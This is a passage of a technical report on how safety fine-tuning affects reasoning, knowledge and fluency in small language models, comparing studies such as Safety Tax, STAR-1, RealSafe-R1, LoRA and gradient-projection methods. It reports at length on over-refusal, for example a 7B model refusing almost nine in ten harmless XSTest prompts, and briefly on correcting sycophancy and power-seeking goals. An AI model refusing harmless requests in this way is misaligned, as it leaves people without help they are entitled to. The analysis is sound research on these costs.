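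After safety training, the 32B model solved 74% of the competition problems but only 58% of the school word problems, which are much easier. Lost ability alone is unlikely to explain this, but refusals or badly formatted answers might. Xie and colleagues found that the 7B models' answers to XSTest contained stock phrases from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question". They attribute the low overlap between maths answers before and after training to the same repetition of stock phrases. If they are right, part of the measured maths loss is over-refusal.

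### A second run at 32B

A year earlier, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, had created DirectRefusal and trained the same 32B model on it, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The model's GPQA score fell from 58.6 to 35.4, almost exactly as in the later study. Its MATH500 score started at 91.6, within a point of Xie and colleagues' starting score, but fell to 48.8 rather than 74.4. The MATH500 loss was therefore 43 points in *Safety Tax* and 18 in the later study, even though the model, data and main settings were the same. The 7B model lost 71 points, which is 53 more than the 32B model lost in Xie and colleagues' study but only 28 more than it lost in *Safety Tax*.

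Random variation between training runs is an obvious possible explanation, since both papers give only one figure for each result. Yuan's eight runs of one recipe at 4 billion parameters, described in the previous section, lost between 17 and 45 points on the same task. Xie and colleagues also report 16.4% accuracy for the 7B model after 600 refusals in one experiment, and 29.0% in another that appears to use the same setting.

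Another difference is that Xie and colleagues cut off every answer, including the reasoning, at 5,000 tokens. This limit can only lower scores, so it can't explain why their trained 32B model scored higher than Huang and colleagues' model. It may have lowered the starting score on AIME, where solutions are long. Before safety training, the 32B model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems with the limit and 12 in Huang and colleagues' test, although a difference of four problems could also be luck.

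The limit probably matters more for the 7B figures. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, while the chat model it came from scored 57.4%. Many answers probably ran past the limit or came out in a form the scoring program couldn't read, since reasoning training is unlikely to have halved the model's knowledge. If long answers lowered the score before safety training, and shorter ones stayed within the limit afterwards, the real loss is larger than the table shows.

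The scoring could also have exaggerated the loss. Xie and colleagues report 19.2% on MATH500 for the original chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, measured 65.2% for what appears to be the same model, and the two groups' safety scores for it agree within about 2 points. The model may therefore be able to solve most of these problems but score below 20% in Xie and colleagues' set-up, probably because of how it writes its answers. The safety-trained model's score of 10.2% could understate its ability in the same way. The direction of the difference between small and larger models looks credible on maths, but how large the difference is remains very uncertain.

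Both models lost more accuracy in safety training than they had gained from reasoning training. The 7B model ended at 26.6% on GSM8K, compared with 60.4% for the chat model it came from. In Huang and colleagues' run, the 32B model ended at 48.8% on MATH500, compared with 65.2% for its chat model. Developers therefore can't assume that this kind of safety training will, at worst, return a model to its earlier performance.

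Losses also differ between models of the same size. Huang and colleagues trained two more 32B reasoning models made from the same chat model. These lost 15.2 and 14.6 points on GPQA, compared with 23.2 for s1.1-32B. The way a model learned to reason changed the loss by 8 or 9 points, nearly as much as the raw GPQA difference between 7B and 32B. Changing the safety data had a larger effect. When trained on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, a dataset with long written reasoning, s1.1-32B lost only 4 points on MATH500 and 7 on GPQA. However, it still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the test requests, compared with 0.8% after DirectRefusal.

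### Two sweeps with small losses at every size

The best evidence against a size effect comes from two studies that start from the same five models. DeepSeek made these models by distilling its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, into smaller Qwen and Llama models.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues updated all the weights of each model on 1,000 harmful requests, paired with answers that refer to written safety policies in their reasoning. They made five passes over the data at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made one pass over 15,000 harmful requests at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in both datasets, and each study kept its training recipe the same across all five model sizes.

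The table gives the average change in points on each study's reasoning tests. For *STAR-1* these are MMLU-Pro, AIME, MATH500, GPQA and HumanEval. For *RealSafe-R1* they are MATH500, AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The paper's own average also includes a truthfulness test, which is left out here. The last column shows how often the *RealSafe-R1* models flatly refused the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest.

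| Model | *STAR-1*: reasoning | *RealSafe-R1*: reasoning | *RealSafe-R1*: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (Qwen) | −1.2 | −1.9 | 18.0% → 72.0% |
| 7B (Qwen) | −3.0 | −1.0 | 8.4% → 88.8% |
| 8B (Llama) | −1.1 | −0.8 | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| 14B (Qwen) | −1.4 | +1.2 | 4.8% → 23.6% |
| 32B (Qwen) | +1.3 | −1.1 | 4.8% → 18.8% |

Neither reasoning column shows losses that shrink steadily with size, and the model that lost most differs between the two. The *STAR-1* models ended with similar average safety scores, which rose from 35.8 to 90.3 at 1.5B and from 68.4 to 96.1 at 32B. The small models lost little reasoning performance despite their larger safety gains.

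These averages are noisy because they give the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 12,102 questions in the *STAR-1* version of MMLU-Pro. Solving one more AIME problem raises a model's *STAR-1* average by 0.7 points. The sweeps can rule out a collapse like the one at 7B with DirectRefusal, but not an extra loss of a point or two in small models.

One set of results fits the idea that small models lose more. On LiveCodeBench, the *RealSafe-R1* models lost 15% of their starting score at 1.5B, 11% at 7B, 9% at 8B, 3% at 14B and 1% at 32B. Out of 166 problems, they solved 3, 6, 5, 3 and 1 fewer, respectively, so the decline is less regular when counted in problems.

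Results with the *STAR-1* data can partly explain why these recipes reduced capability so much less than DirectRefusal did. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the same 1,000 examples, also for five passes, and its MATH500 score fell from 81.4 to 54.3. In the original *STAR-1* experiment, the 7B model's score rose from 86.2 to 87.4. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, and their model had learned to reason from far fewer examples. The experiments don't separate these two explanations, and the 5,000-token limit may also have contributed. The difference between these two 7B results, obtained with identical safety data, is larger than most of the differences between model sizes.

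In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom covered an even wider range of model sizes. They trained all the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and six distilled models, from 1.5B to 671B parameters, on one dataset of about 50,000 examples, and reported no significant decline in maths, science or coding. But they had mixed ordinary reasoning examples into the safety data to prevent such a decline, so their result is weak evidence about how safety data alone affects these skills.

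Safety training can also reduce reasoning ability in models above 8 billion parameters. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), safety training that updated all the weights lowered reasoning accuracy at 7B, 8B and 14B, though training with LoRA largely avoided the loss. The models also come from two architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

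### Over-refusal in the smallest models

The most striking differences in the table are in refusals of harmless prompts (last column). After *RealSafe-R1* training, the 7B model refused almost nine in ten of these prompts, and the 32B model fewer than two in ten. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe the increase as slight, which is fair for the 32B model but hardly for the 7B. The same 7B model gained a point on MATH500, so testing only its maths would have suggested that the training had not reduced its capabilities.

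A gap of 70 points on 250 prompts is too large to be sampling error. Size may not be the whole cause, however, because the small models also became stricter with unsafe prompts. On those in XSTest, the 7B model refused 98% and the 32B model 81%. Some of the extra over-refusal may therefore come from a stronger overall tendency to refuse, and the gap would probably be smaller between models that refuse unsafe prompts equally often.

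The distilled models also differ in origin. According to Zhang, Lei and colleagues, the 1.5B and 7B models come from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, while the 8B, 14B and 32B models come from general-purpose models. The sharp drop in over-refusal falls between these two groups, from 88.8% at 7B to 35.6% at 8B. One billion extra parameters seem unlikely to explain all of it. The maths models may have had less training in telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

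The trend is milder but still visible among the three general models, where refusals of harmless prompts rose by 29 points at 8B, 19 at 14B and 14 at 32B. This comparison is better evidence for a size effect than the full range from 1.5B to 32B, but it still includes only one training run per size, and the 8B model is a Llama while the other two are Qwen models.

### Knowledge and fluency

MMLU-Pro measures knowledge most precisely because it has so many questions, although it also tests reasoning. In *STAR-1*, the score fell by 1.3 points for the 1.5B model and rose by 0.5 at 7B, 0.3 at 8B, 0.4 at 14B and 1.2 at 32B. The standard error of each change is about 0.6 points, even if the scores before and after training are treated as independent, so the loss at 1.5B and the gain at 32B are both just large enough to distinguish from noise.

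Wang, Tu and colleagues repeated the training on the two smallest models with three other datasets. All four are included here:

| Safety data | MMLU-Pro change at 1.5B | MMLU-Pro change at 7B |
|---|---|---|
| *STAR-1*, 1,000 best-rated examples | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| *STAR-1*, 1,000 lower-rated examples | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | −2.4 | −0.6 |

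The 1.5B model lost between 1 and 3 points in all four cases, and the 7B model lost less in three of them. But the four results in each column share one baseline, so if the 1.5B model happened to score a point too high before training, all four of its losses would be a point too large. The 1.5B model probably lost slightly more knowledge than the 7B model, but the evidence is weak.

At the higher learning rate, the MMLU-Pro score of Xie and colleagues' 7B model fell from 28.7% to 11.5% after training on DirectRefusal, and to 4.3% after training on R1-ACT, another safety dataset. Random guessing would score about 10%, so 11.5% is close to chance. For the score to drop to 4.3%, many answers must have been refusals, unfinished or unreadable, so it can't be used to measure how much the model still knows.

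Evidence on fluency is thinner still, and most of it concerns one size. In one example of fluency damage, the 7B models repeated stock phrases from the safety data where a varied answer belonged. Xie and colleagues also compared the 7B model's maths answers before and after DirectRefusal training, measuring shared words and similarity of meaning. Similarity fell as the number of refusals in the training data rose. This doesn't measure fluency directly, because an answer can differ from the old one and still be fluent. A proper comparison would give harmless requests to models of several sizes and check the answers for repetition, early stopping and nonsense.

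### Preference training from 0.5B to 7B

For preference training, Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight algorithms on Qwen2.5 chat models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B. All the algorithms used GSM8K's practice problems. SFT learned from the official solutions, and the others learned from the models' own attempts. Li therefore mostly measured how well each algorithm teaches school maths. The capability costs this report covers would show up on other tests.

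Li's training method varied with model size. Li updated all the weights in models up to 3B but used LoRA at 7B. To check the effect of LoRA, Li repeated some of the 3B training with it and got nearly the same scores as with full training. Li ran the three reinforcement-learning algorithms only on the two smallest models. The maths test prompts also varied, with no worked examples at 0.5B and eight at 1.5B and 7B.

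One of the algorithms, SimPO, simplifies DPO by dropping the frozen reference model. Its loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. Dividing by length stops long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. Without a reference model, however, nothing in the loss compares the model with its earlier self.

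These are the changes on GSM8K for SFT and two of the preference methods:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Change after SFT | +14.4 | +23.2 | +7.7 | +0.6 |
| Change after DPO | +14.4 | +17.9 | +3.8 | +8.0 |
| Change after SimPO | +6.5 | +7.5 | −3.8 | +10.0 |

SimPO left the 3B model below its starting score but was the best of the five methods Li ran at 7B. Li concludes that the best algorithm depends on model size, and advises developers to test at the size they intend to release. The advice is sensible, but the reversal may have more to do with formatting than with mathematics.

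The 3B model's starting score is the first sign of a problem with the scoring, because a 3B model should not do worse than one half its size. When Li used a more lenient program to extract the answers, the same model scored 62.9% instead of 10.7%. After SFT, the strict and lenient scores differed by 26 points. If that figure is from the run in the table, the SFT model scored about 45% on the lenient count, about 18 points below its starting score, even though the strict count shows a gain of 8 points.

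At 7B, the lenient program would have nearly erased SimPO's advantage over SFT. On the strict count, SimPO scored 85.8% and SFT scored 76.4%. On the lenient count, SimPO scored 4.9 points lower and SFT 3.9 points higher, which puts both at roughly 80 to 81%. A lenient program can lower a score when it picks up the wrong number. Li also recognises that formatting helps explain the reversal.

The small number of runs is another weakness. A bug gave every supervised run the same data order, so runs with different seeds mostly came out identical. Li fixed it and repeated the training at 1.5B and 3B. Two DPO runs at 3B then scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a difference as large as DPO's average gain at that size.

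Scores outside the maths tests hardly changed. At 1.5B, the average on three general tests (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) was 59.3 before training and between 59.0 and 59.5 afterwards. At 7B, the methods scored within 0.7 points of each other. These tests compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so they would miss refusals, repetition and broken formatting. Li's learning rate was also very low, one fiftieth of the rate used with DirectRefusal. Light preference training on maths apparently does little harm to general ability at 1.5B or 7B, which counts against the view that small models always lose capability.

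Other DPO results at similar sizes are less reassuring. Li's 7B model gained 8 points on GSM8K, the task it was trained for. Sun and colleagues found that DPO on safety examples lowered an 8B Llama model's MMLU score by about 5 points. The two results used different data, models and tests, so their average would not represent a typical loss from DPO. For ordinary chat preferences, the 2022 Anthropic experiment is still the main evidence that covers both small and large models, despite its mismatched feedback data.

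### Where extra size stops helping

Another way to look for a size effect is to compare finished models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 121 released models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy, including jailbreaks, invented facts, insecure code and over-refusal. Within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the overall score rose quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that. Qwen3.5, for example, scored 59.0 at 0.8B, 73.4 at 4B and 76.3 at 27B.

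Deniz and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour. This is plausible, but the overall score also includes tests of factual accuracy and resistance to misleading wording, which improve with general ability. The study also compares finished models with each other, not with their own versions before safety training. It therefore doesn't measure capability cost, such as how much reasoning ability a model lost in reaching the plateau.

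On an over-refusal scale where higher scores mean fewer mistaken refusals, Qwen3.5 scores 78.7 at 9B and 79.6 at 27B. Its safety scores are also close, at 86.6 and 85.6. At least in these two finished models, the smaller one is almost as good at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Heavy over-refusal like that of *RealSafe-R1* therefore looks more like a result of particular training recipes than an unavoidable effect of small size. However, 9B is already well above the size at which scores level off, and a 1B or 2B model might do worse.

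Canale measured how much correction models of different sizes need. Using one LoRA recipe on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, Canale counted the training examples required to bring an unwanted behaviour below a fixed rate. The behaviours were choosing false answers, stating risky goals such as seeking power, and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The results follow the form

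$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $B$ the computing effort and $a$ a constant. An exponent $\alpha$ of 1 means that effort grows in proportion to size. At 0, every size needs the same effort.

| Behaviour to correct | Exponent for computing effort | Interval used for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky goals | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
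| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The compute needed to train on one example is roughly proportional to the model's size, so the exponent for the number of examples is about 1 lower than the exponent for compute. Correcting risky goals in a model ten times as large takes about 30% as many examples but three times as much compute. Correcting false answers takes about an eleventh as many examples. Small models are therefore harder to correct in the sense that they need more examples. For sycophancy, the interval is too wide to tell whether the compute needed grows more slowly than model size.

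Much of the larger models' advantage on false answers came from their lower starting error rates. Before any correction, the largest model chose false answers 12% of the time, already close to the 10% target, while the smallest did so 53% of the time. When Canale instead set each model's target at half its own starting error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (recalculated with a matching stopping rule) to 0.57.

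Most of the effect of size occurs among the smallest models. When the fit includes only models with at least 3B parameters, the exponents rise to 0.18 for false answers and 0.71 for risky goals. A separate analysis of text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters gives an exponent of 0.60 for the compute needed to make them resist adversarial text.

All these exponents describe effort rather than lost capability, but Canale also counted a run as successful only if the model's score on 500 MMLU questions stayed within 2 points of its starting value. In the runs that Canale plots, only the 0.5B model lost capability during correction. It met the target in one of its six runs on false answers and risky goals. In a repeat with Qwen3 models, the 0.6B model never met either target. In models of 1.5B and above, correction by LoRA left MMLU scores roughly unchanged, although a loss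 of a point or two would be hard to detect with 500 questions.

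## Direct training recipes that limit the loss

Canale's corrections all used LoRA, which is also the least resource-intensive way to train a small model directly, so it is a sensible place to start. The alternatives are to remove the part of each update that would damage other skills, train on a reward instead of example answers, generate preference data automatically, or add alignment data during pretraining. Most of the evidence comes from 7B and 8B models, with much less from models below 3B.

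### Refusals from a rank-1 update

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a^\top$, so for an input $x$ the adapter changes the layer's output by $\alpha\,(a^\top x)\,b$. The number $a^\top x$ measures how far the input points in one direction, and the output can move only along $b$. Such an adapter could learn to detect harmful requests and push the model towards a refusal, while inputs with $a^\top x = 0$ pass through unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it has only 8,192 trainable numbers.

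In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusal should need little more than this. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes) can control much of its refusal behaviour. Training all the weights changes far more than one direction. To show this, they took the weight changes $\Delta W$ from full training of a 14B model and computed their stable rank,

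$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_2^2},$$

which roughly counts the directions in which a matrix has changed substantially. Most layers came out between 40 and 100. Their hypothesis is that refusing needs very little of this change and that the rest disturbs reasoning.

The LoRA tests covered three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (7B, 8B and 14B), trained on the blunt refusals in DirectRefusal. The adapters had rank 1 and covered only the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. On 310 harmful requests from StrongReject, LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did. Full training lowered their accuracy on AIME, GPQA and two coding tests, while the LoRA models stayed close to their starting scores. With LoRA, the 14B model lost a little accuracy on coding and the 8B model on AIME, and the 7B model sometimes improved.

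Experiments on the 14B model also tested where to put the adapter. Adapting only the "up" projection, one of the three matrices in each MLP layer, worked as well as adapting all three, and better on coding. Adapting layers 17 to 32 of the 48 gave a better balance than adapting earlier or later ones. Higher ranks brought no clear benefit, but the comparison mixes rank with step size. $\alpha$ seems to have stayed at 16 throughout, so a rank-1 update was multiplied by 16 and a rank-4 update by only 4.

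There is a similar doubt about the main result. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both LoRA and full training. That is high for full training, and the *STAR-1* sweep described earlier updated all the weights at a fifth of that rate with only small losses. Some of LoRA's advantage may therefore come from using too high a rate for full training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also didn't test jailbreaks or harmless prompts that look harmful, so the LoRA models could be over-refusing without it showing in these scores.

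### Where LoRA stops helping

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also worked out a simplified linear model in which a network that has learned an old task is trained on a new one. Once the adapter's rank is high enough for the new task, the damage to the old one obeys

$$L_{\text{old}} \le C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{D} + \text{a small term}.$$

Here $C$ is the loss of a model that predicts nothing useful on the old task, $\Delta$ is the number of ranks beyond what the new task needs, and $D$ is the old task's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions it is spread across. When $\Delta$ is 3, the bound is about 2.5% of $C$ for $D = 118.5$ and 19% for $D = 15.5$. For $D = 1.2$, the bound exceeds $C$ and is too loose to be useful.

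If reasoning has a high $D$ and instruction following a low one, LoRA should protect reasoning much better than instruction following. Both values are assumptions, since nobody measured $D$ for either skill in a real language model, but an experiment on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was consistent with the theory. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and ability when ability was measured with COPA, MultiRC and CB, short tests of language understanding that the paper treats as instruction following. This result is unfavorable for phone developers, whose models are mostly ordinary instruction-tuned ones of about this size. However, the experiment changed the model's size, its family and the skill to be preserved all at once, so it can't show which change mattered.

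Sun and colleagues ran a larger test on 7B and 8B models. IFEval measures instruction following, and higher StrongReject scores mean safer answers. The "projection" rows show results for the method described below.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B: StrongReject | Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B: StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 56.6 | 64.3 | 44.8 |
| SFT, all weights | 57.1 | 97.3 | 57.3 | 90.5 |
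| SFT, LoRA | 51.2 | 96.6 | 51.4 | 95.5 |
| SFT, projection | 60.3 | 94.8 | 63.0 | 87.4 |
| DPO, all weights | 41.2 | 97.7 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| DPO, LoRA | 59.0 | 87.4 | 61.6 | 69.0 |
| DPO, projection | 63.8 | 85.9 | 63.4 | 72.6 |
| SFT then DPO, all weights | 43.3 | 99.9 | 51.9 | 95.5 |
| SFT then DPO, LoRA | 16.8 | 99.9 | 29.4 | 100.0 |
| SFT then DPO, projection | 57.7 | 94.5 | 64.0 | 97.1 |

With SFT, LoRA lost about 6 points more instruction following than full training did, on both models. With SFT followed by DPO, LoRA's losses were severe. The Llama model's GPQA score also fell to 10.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers must have been refusals or unreadable. With DPO alone on Llama, LoRA did better than full training, but the resulting model was about 10 points less safe. The LoRA runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and the full runs 10⁻⁶, so the comparison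 doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA's lower rank. Even so, a developer can't assume that LoRA will limit capability loss just because it trains few weights.

### A perfect ability score and no safety

QLoRA is LoRA training on a model whose frozen weights are stored in 4 bits each, which lets a 7B model train on one graphics card. Xie and colleagues used it to train the reasoning model s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal, and then again on the same refusals after the model had rewritten them in its own words.

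| s1.1-7B | Average reasoning score | Average safety score | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1% |
| QLoRA, original refusals | 58.0 | 38.3 | 56.8% |
| QLoRA, rewritten refusals | 59.2 | 98.7 | 4.7% |

Plain QLoRA preserved reasoning but left the model exactly as unsafe as before, so the reasoning column alone would wrongly suggest that it had removed the safety tax. The last row shows that the set-up itself could work. The next section explains why rewriting helps.

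The middle row matches the untrained model to the decimal on all three safety tests behind the average, on GSM8K, and on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. This is strange even for a failed run, because moving a model to 4 bits normally changes some answers by itself. The adapter may have learned almost nothing, or it may not have been active in some of the tests. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because when Xie and colleagues trained all the weights on only ten of these refusals, average safety rose from 38.3 to 89.3.

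Before comparing ability scores, then, a developer should send the trained model a few dozen harmful requests and check that its answers have changed.

The ten-example result also suggests that using less data is a simple way to reduce the loss. As the number of DirectRefusal examples grew from 100 to 600, the fully trained model's maths accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%. Using less data doesn't reduce over-refusal in the same way. Before training, the model refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest. After training on ten refusals, which contain nothing to show the model when to answer, it refused about 48% of them, and after 1,000 it refused about 50%.

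### Removing the damaging part of an update

Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If $g$ is the gradient of the safety loss and $u$ is a direction of length 1 that matters for some other skill, the part of $g$ along $u$ can be subtracted:

$$\tilde g = g - (u^\top g)\,u.$$

With several protected directions, they become the columns of a matrix $U$ and the formula becomes $\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g)$.

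Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of its maths loss is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The safety gradient is $g = (2, -4)$. Then $u^\top g = 1.2 - 3.2 = -2$, and

$$\tilde g = (2, -4) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4).$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step changes the weights by $(-0.02, 0.04)$. To a first approximation, this lowers the safety loss by 0.20 and raises the maths loss by 0.10. The projected step, $(-0.032, 0.024)$, lowers the safety loss by 0.16, which is 80% as much, and leaves the maths loss unchanged.

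The approximation holds only for small steps, and only for the skills that $u$ represents. The formula also removes the overlap when the safety step would improve maths, so that improvement is lost. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, which can tilt it back towards $u$ if the rescaling comes after the projection.

Sun and colleagues' version, orthogonal gradient projection, protects two directions, the gradients of the training loss on 200 helpful answers and on 200 truthful ones. These gradients change as the model does, so the researchers recompute them every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B and SFT, recomputed directions gave an IFEval score of 63.0, while directions computed only once gave 58.0, barely above the 57.3 of unprotected training.

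The clearest success in the table above is Qwen2.5-7B after SFT and DPO. It scores 12 points higher on instruction following with projection than without, and is slightly safer. With 541 prompts, that gap is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, although each figure appears to come from a single training run. However, its MMLU score fell from 73.5 to 70.6 with projection, compared with 72.1 after ordinary training. On Llama, projection improved instruction following, but safety was 2 to 12 points lower, so part of the gain may come from weaker safety training.

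This is also one of the few methods with results on very small models:

| Qwen2.5 model | IFEval before | IFEval after SFT | IFEval with projection | StrongReject after SFT | StrongReject with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 22.6 | 17.2 | 23.8 | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| 3B | 54.7 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| 7B | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 90.5 | 87.4 |

At all three sizes, projection recovered most or all of the lost instruction following but lowered safety by 1 to 3 points. The differences at 0.5B and 3B are small enough that chance could account for much of them. Over-refusal was again not measured, since Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest.

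Computing the extra gradients lengthened an SFT run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in 10,000 general examples instead lengthened it to 4 hours 5 minutes. Memory may be a bigger obstacle, because each protected direction has one number per weight, so two of them take roughly 30 GB for a 7B model at 16 bits.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the model's activations instead of its losses. Niu and colleagues presented the method, NSPO for short, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They run 1,000 general examples through the model and collect the inputs to each weight matrix $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K$. If an update satisfies $\Delta W\,K = 0$, then

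$$(W + \Delta W)K = WK,$$

and the layer treats those examples exactly as before. To enforce this, they compute $KK^\top$, keep the eigenvectors $\hat U$ whose eigenvalues are close to zero, and multiply every safety gradient by $\hat U\hat U^\top$. These are the directions that general text hardly uses. The two-weight example works here too, with $(0.6, 0.8)$ as the direction of the inputs from general text and $(2, -4)$ as one row of the gradient, and gives the same $(3.2, -2.4)$.

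Real activations spread at least slightly into almost every direction, so the method needs a cut-off for what counts as close to zero. A higher cut-off leaves more room for safety training but protects existing capabilities less. Collecting a larger set of general examples has the opposite effect.

Niu and colleagues combine the projection with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each harmful prompt, a 12-billion-parameter guard model scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. On SORRY-Bench, the share of harmful answers fell from 34% to 17% for Llama-3-8B and from 42% to 20% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's scores on seven ability tests stayed level or rose slightly. Most of Llama's scores moved by less than a point, but it lost about 3 points on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of a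 weaker model.

DPO on the same safety labels made Llama about as safe on SORRY-Bench (15%) but cut its GSM8K score from 75.4 to 62.6, while NSPO's score was 76.4. This comparison isn't decisive, because the listed $\beta$ for DPO is 0.001, which lets the model drift very far from its starting point. The general examples also came partly from GSM8K's own dataset, so this test favors NSPO, although the MATH and coding scores also held up.

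A more informative comparison keeps the reinforcement learning the same and varies the restraint on it. With no restraint, training made the models safe but damaged their other abilities. The usual KL penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety, while projection kept most of both. However, Niu and colleagues seem to have tried only one penalty strength, which they report as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. A better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap with projection.

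None of the tests measures over-refusal, and this omission matters more than usual because the guard model gives a flat refusal the maximum score. Although the method is for small models, it doesn't suit small budgets. Training took about 4 hours on four data-centre cards, and memory use peaked at 72 GB on a card.

### Rewards in place of example answers

Reinforcement learning may reduce the capability loss somewhat even without projection. The model learns from its own answers rather than someone else's wording, so training is less likely to change how it writes about other subjects.

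*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts from the *STAR-1* safety data. SFT used the dataset's written answers. Reinforcement learning used only the prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the reasoning and answer together. Higher scores are better in every row, and AIR-Bench measures how often the model refuses harmful requests.

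| Test | R1-distilled 7B: before | SFT | RL | Qwen3-8B: before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ (safety) | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| AIR-Bench (safety) | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.2 | 47.5 | 49.7 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH500 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.3 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 75.2 |

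Reinforcement learning produced more refusals on AIR-Bench for both models. The evidence that it preserves reasoning better than SFT is weak, because SFT on this dataset reduced reasoning scores so little. The gaps of 1 or 2 points on GPQA's 198 questions are well within the noise, and a different method scored higher for each model. The 2.7-point advantage on AIME is less than one problem out of 30.

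The choice of SFT data made far more difference. Training on another dataset, R2D-R1, lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 74.2 to 60.1. Training on SafeChain made the model less safe, lowering its AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. Reinforcement learning can avoid this risk because it needs prompts and a reward model but no written answers that suit the model.

Jia and colleagues explain their results through entropy, a measure of how undecided a model is about its next token. They measured it at words such as "wait" and "hmm", where a reasoning model often changes course. On maths problems, average entropy at these points was 3.12 before training, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after SFT. They conclude that SFT narrows the model's search for solutions and so harms its reasoning. But in their table the SFT model did slightly better on AIME than the original, so any narrowing did no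 visible harm there. They did not test jailbreaks or over-refusal, so a higher refusal rate on AIR-Bench could partly reflect a model that refuses more requests of every kind.

### Preference data made for the model at hand

Public safety datasets contain other models' mistakes. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-MOA, a loop that finds the mistakes of the model being trained, without human labels. The paper tests it on four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B.

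Each round starts with 1,000 harmful prompts. One helper model expands them and another disguises their intent. The small model writes several answers to each, and two larger models score the answers for safety and helpfulness. The program then pairs more helpful answers with less helpful ones and records their safety scores. Once about 1,000 pairs have accumulated, the small model trains on them using a form of DPO that weights safety at 99% and helpfulness at 1%. The next round's prompts target the updated model. Over 15 rounds, the small model went through five to eight training stages.

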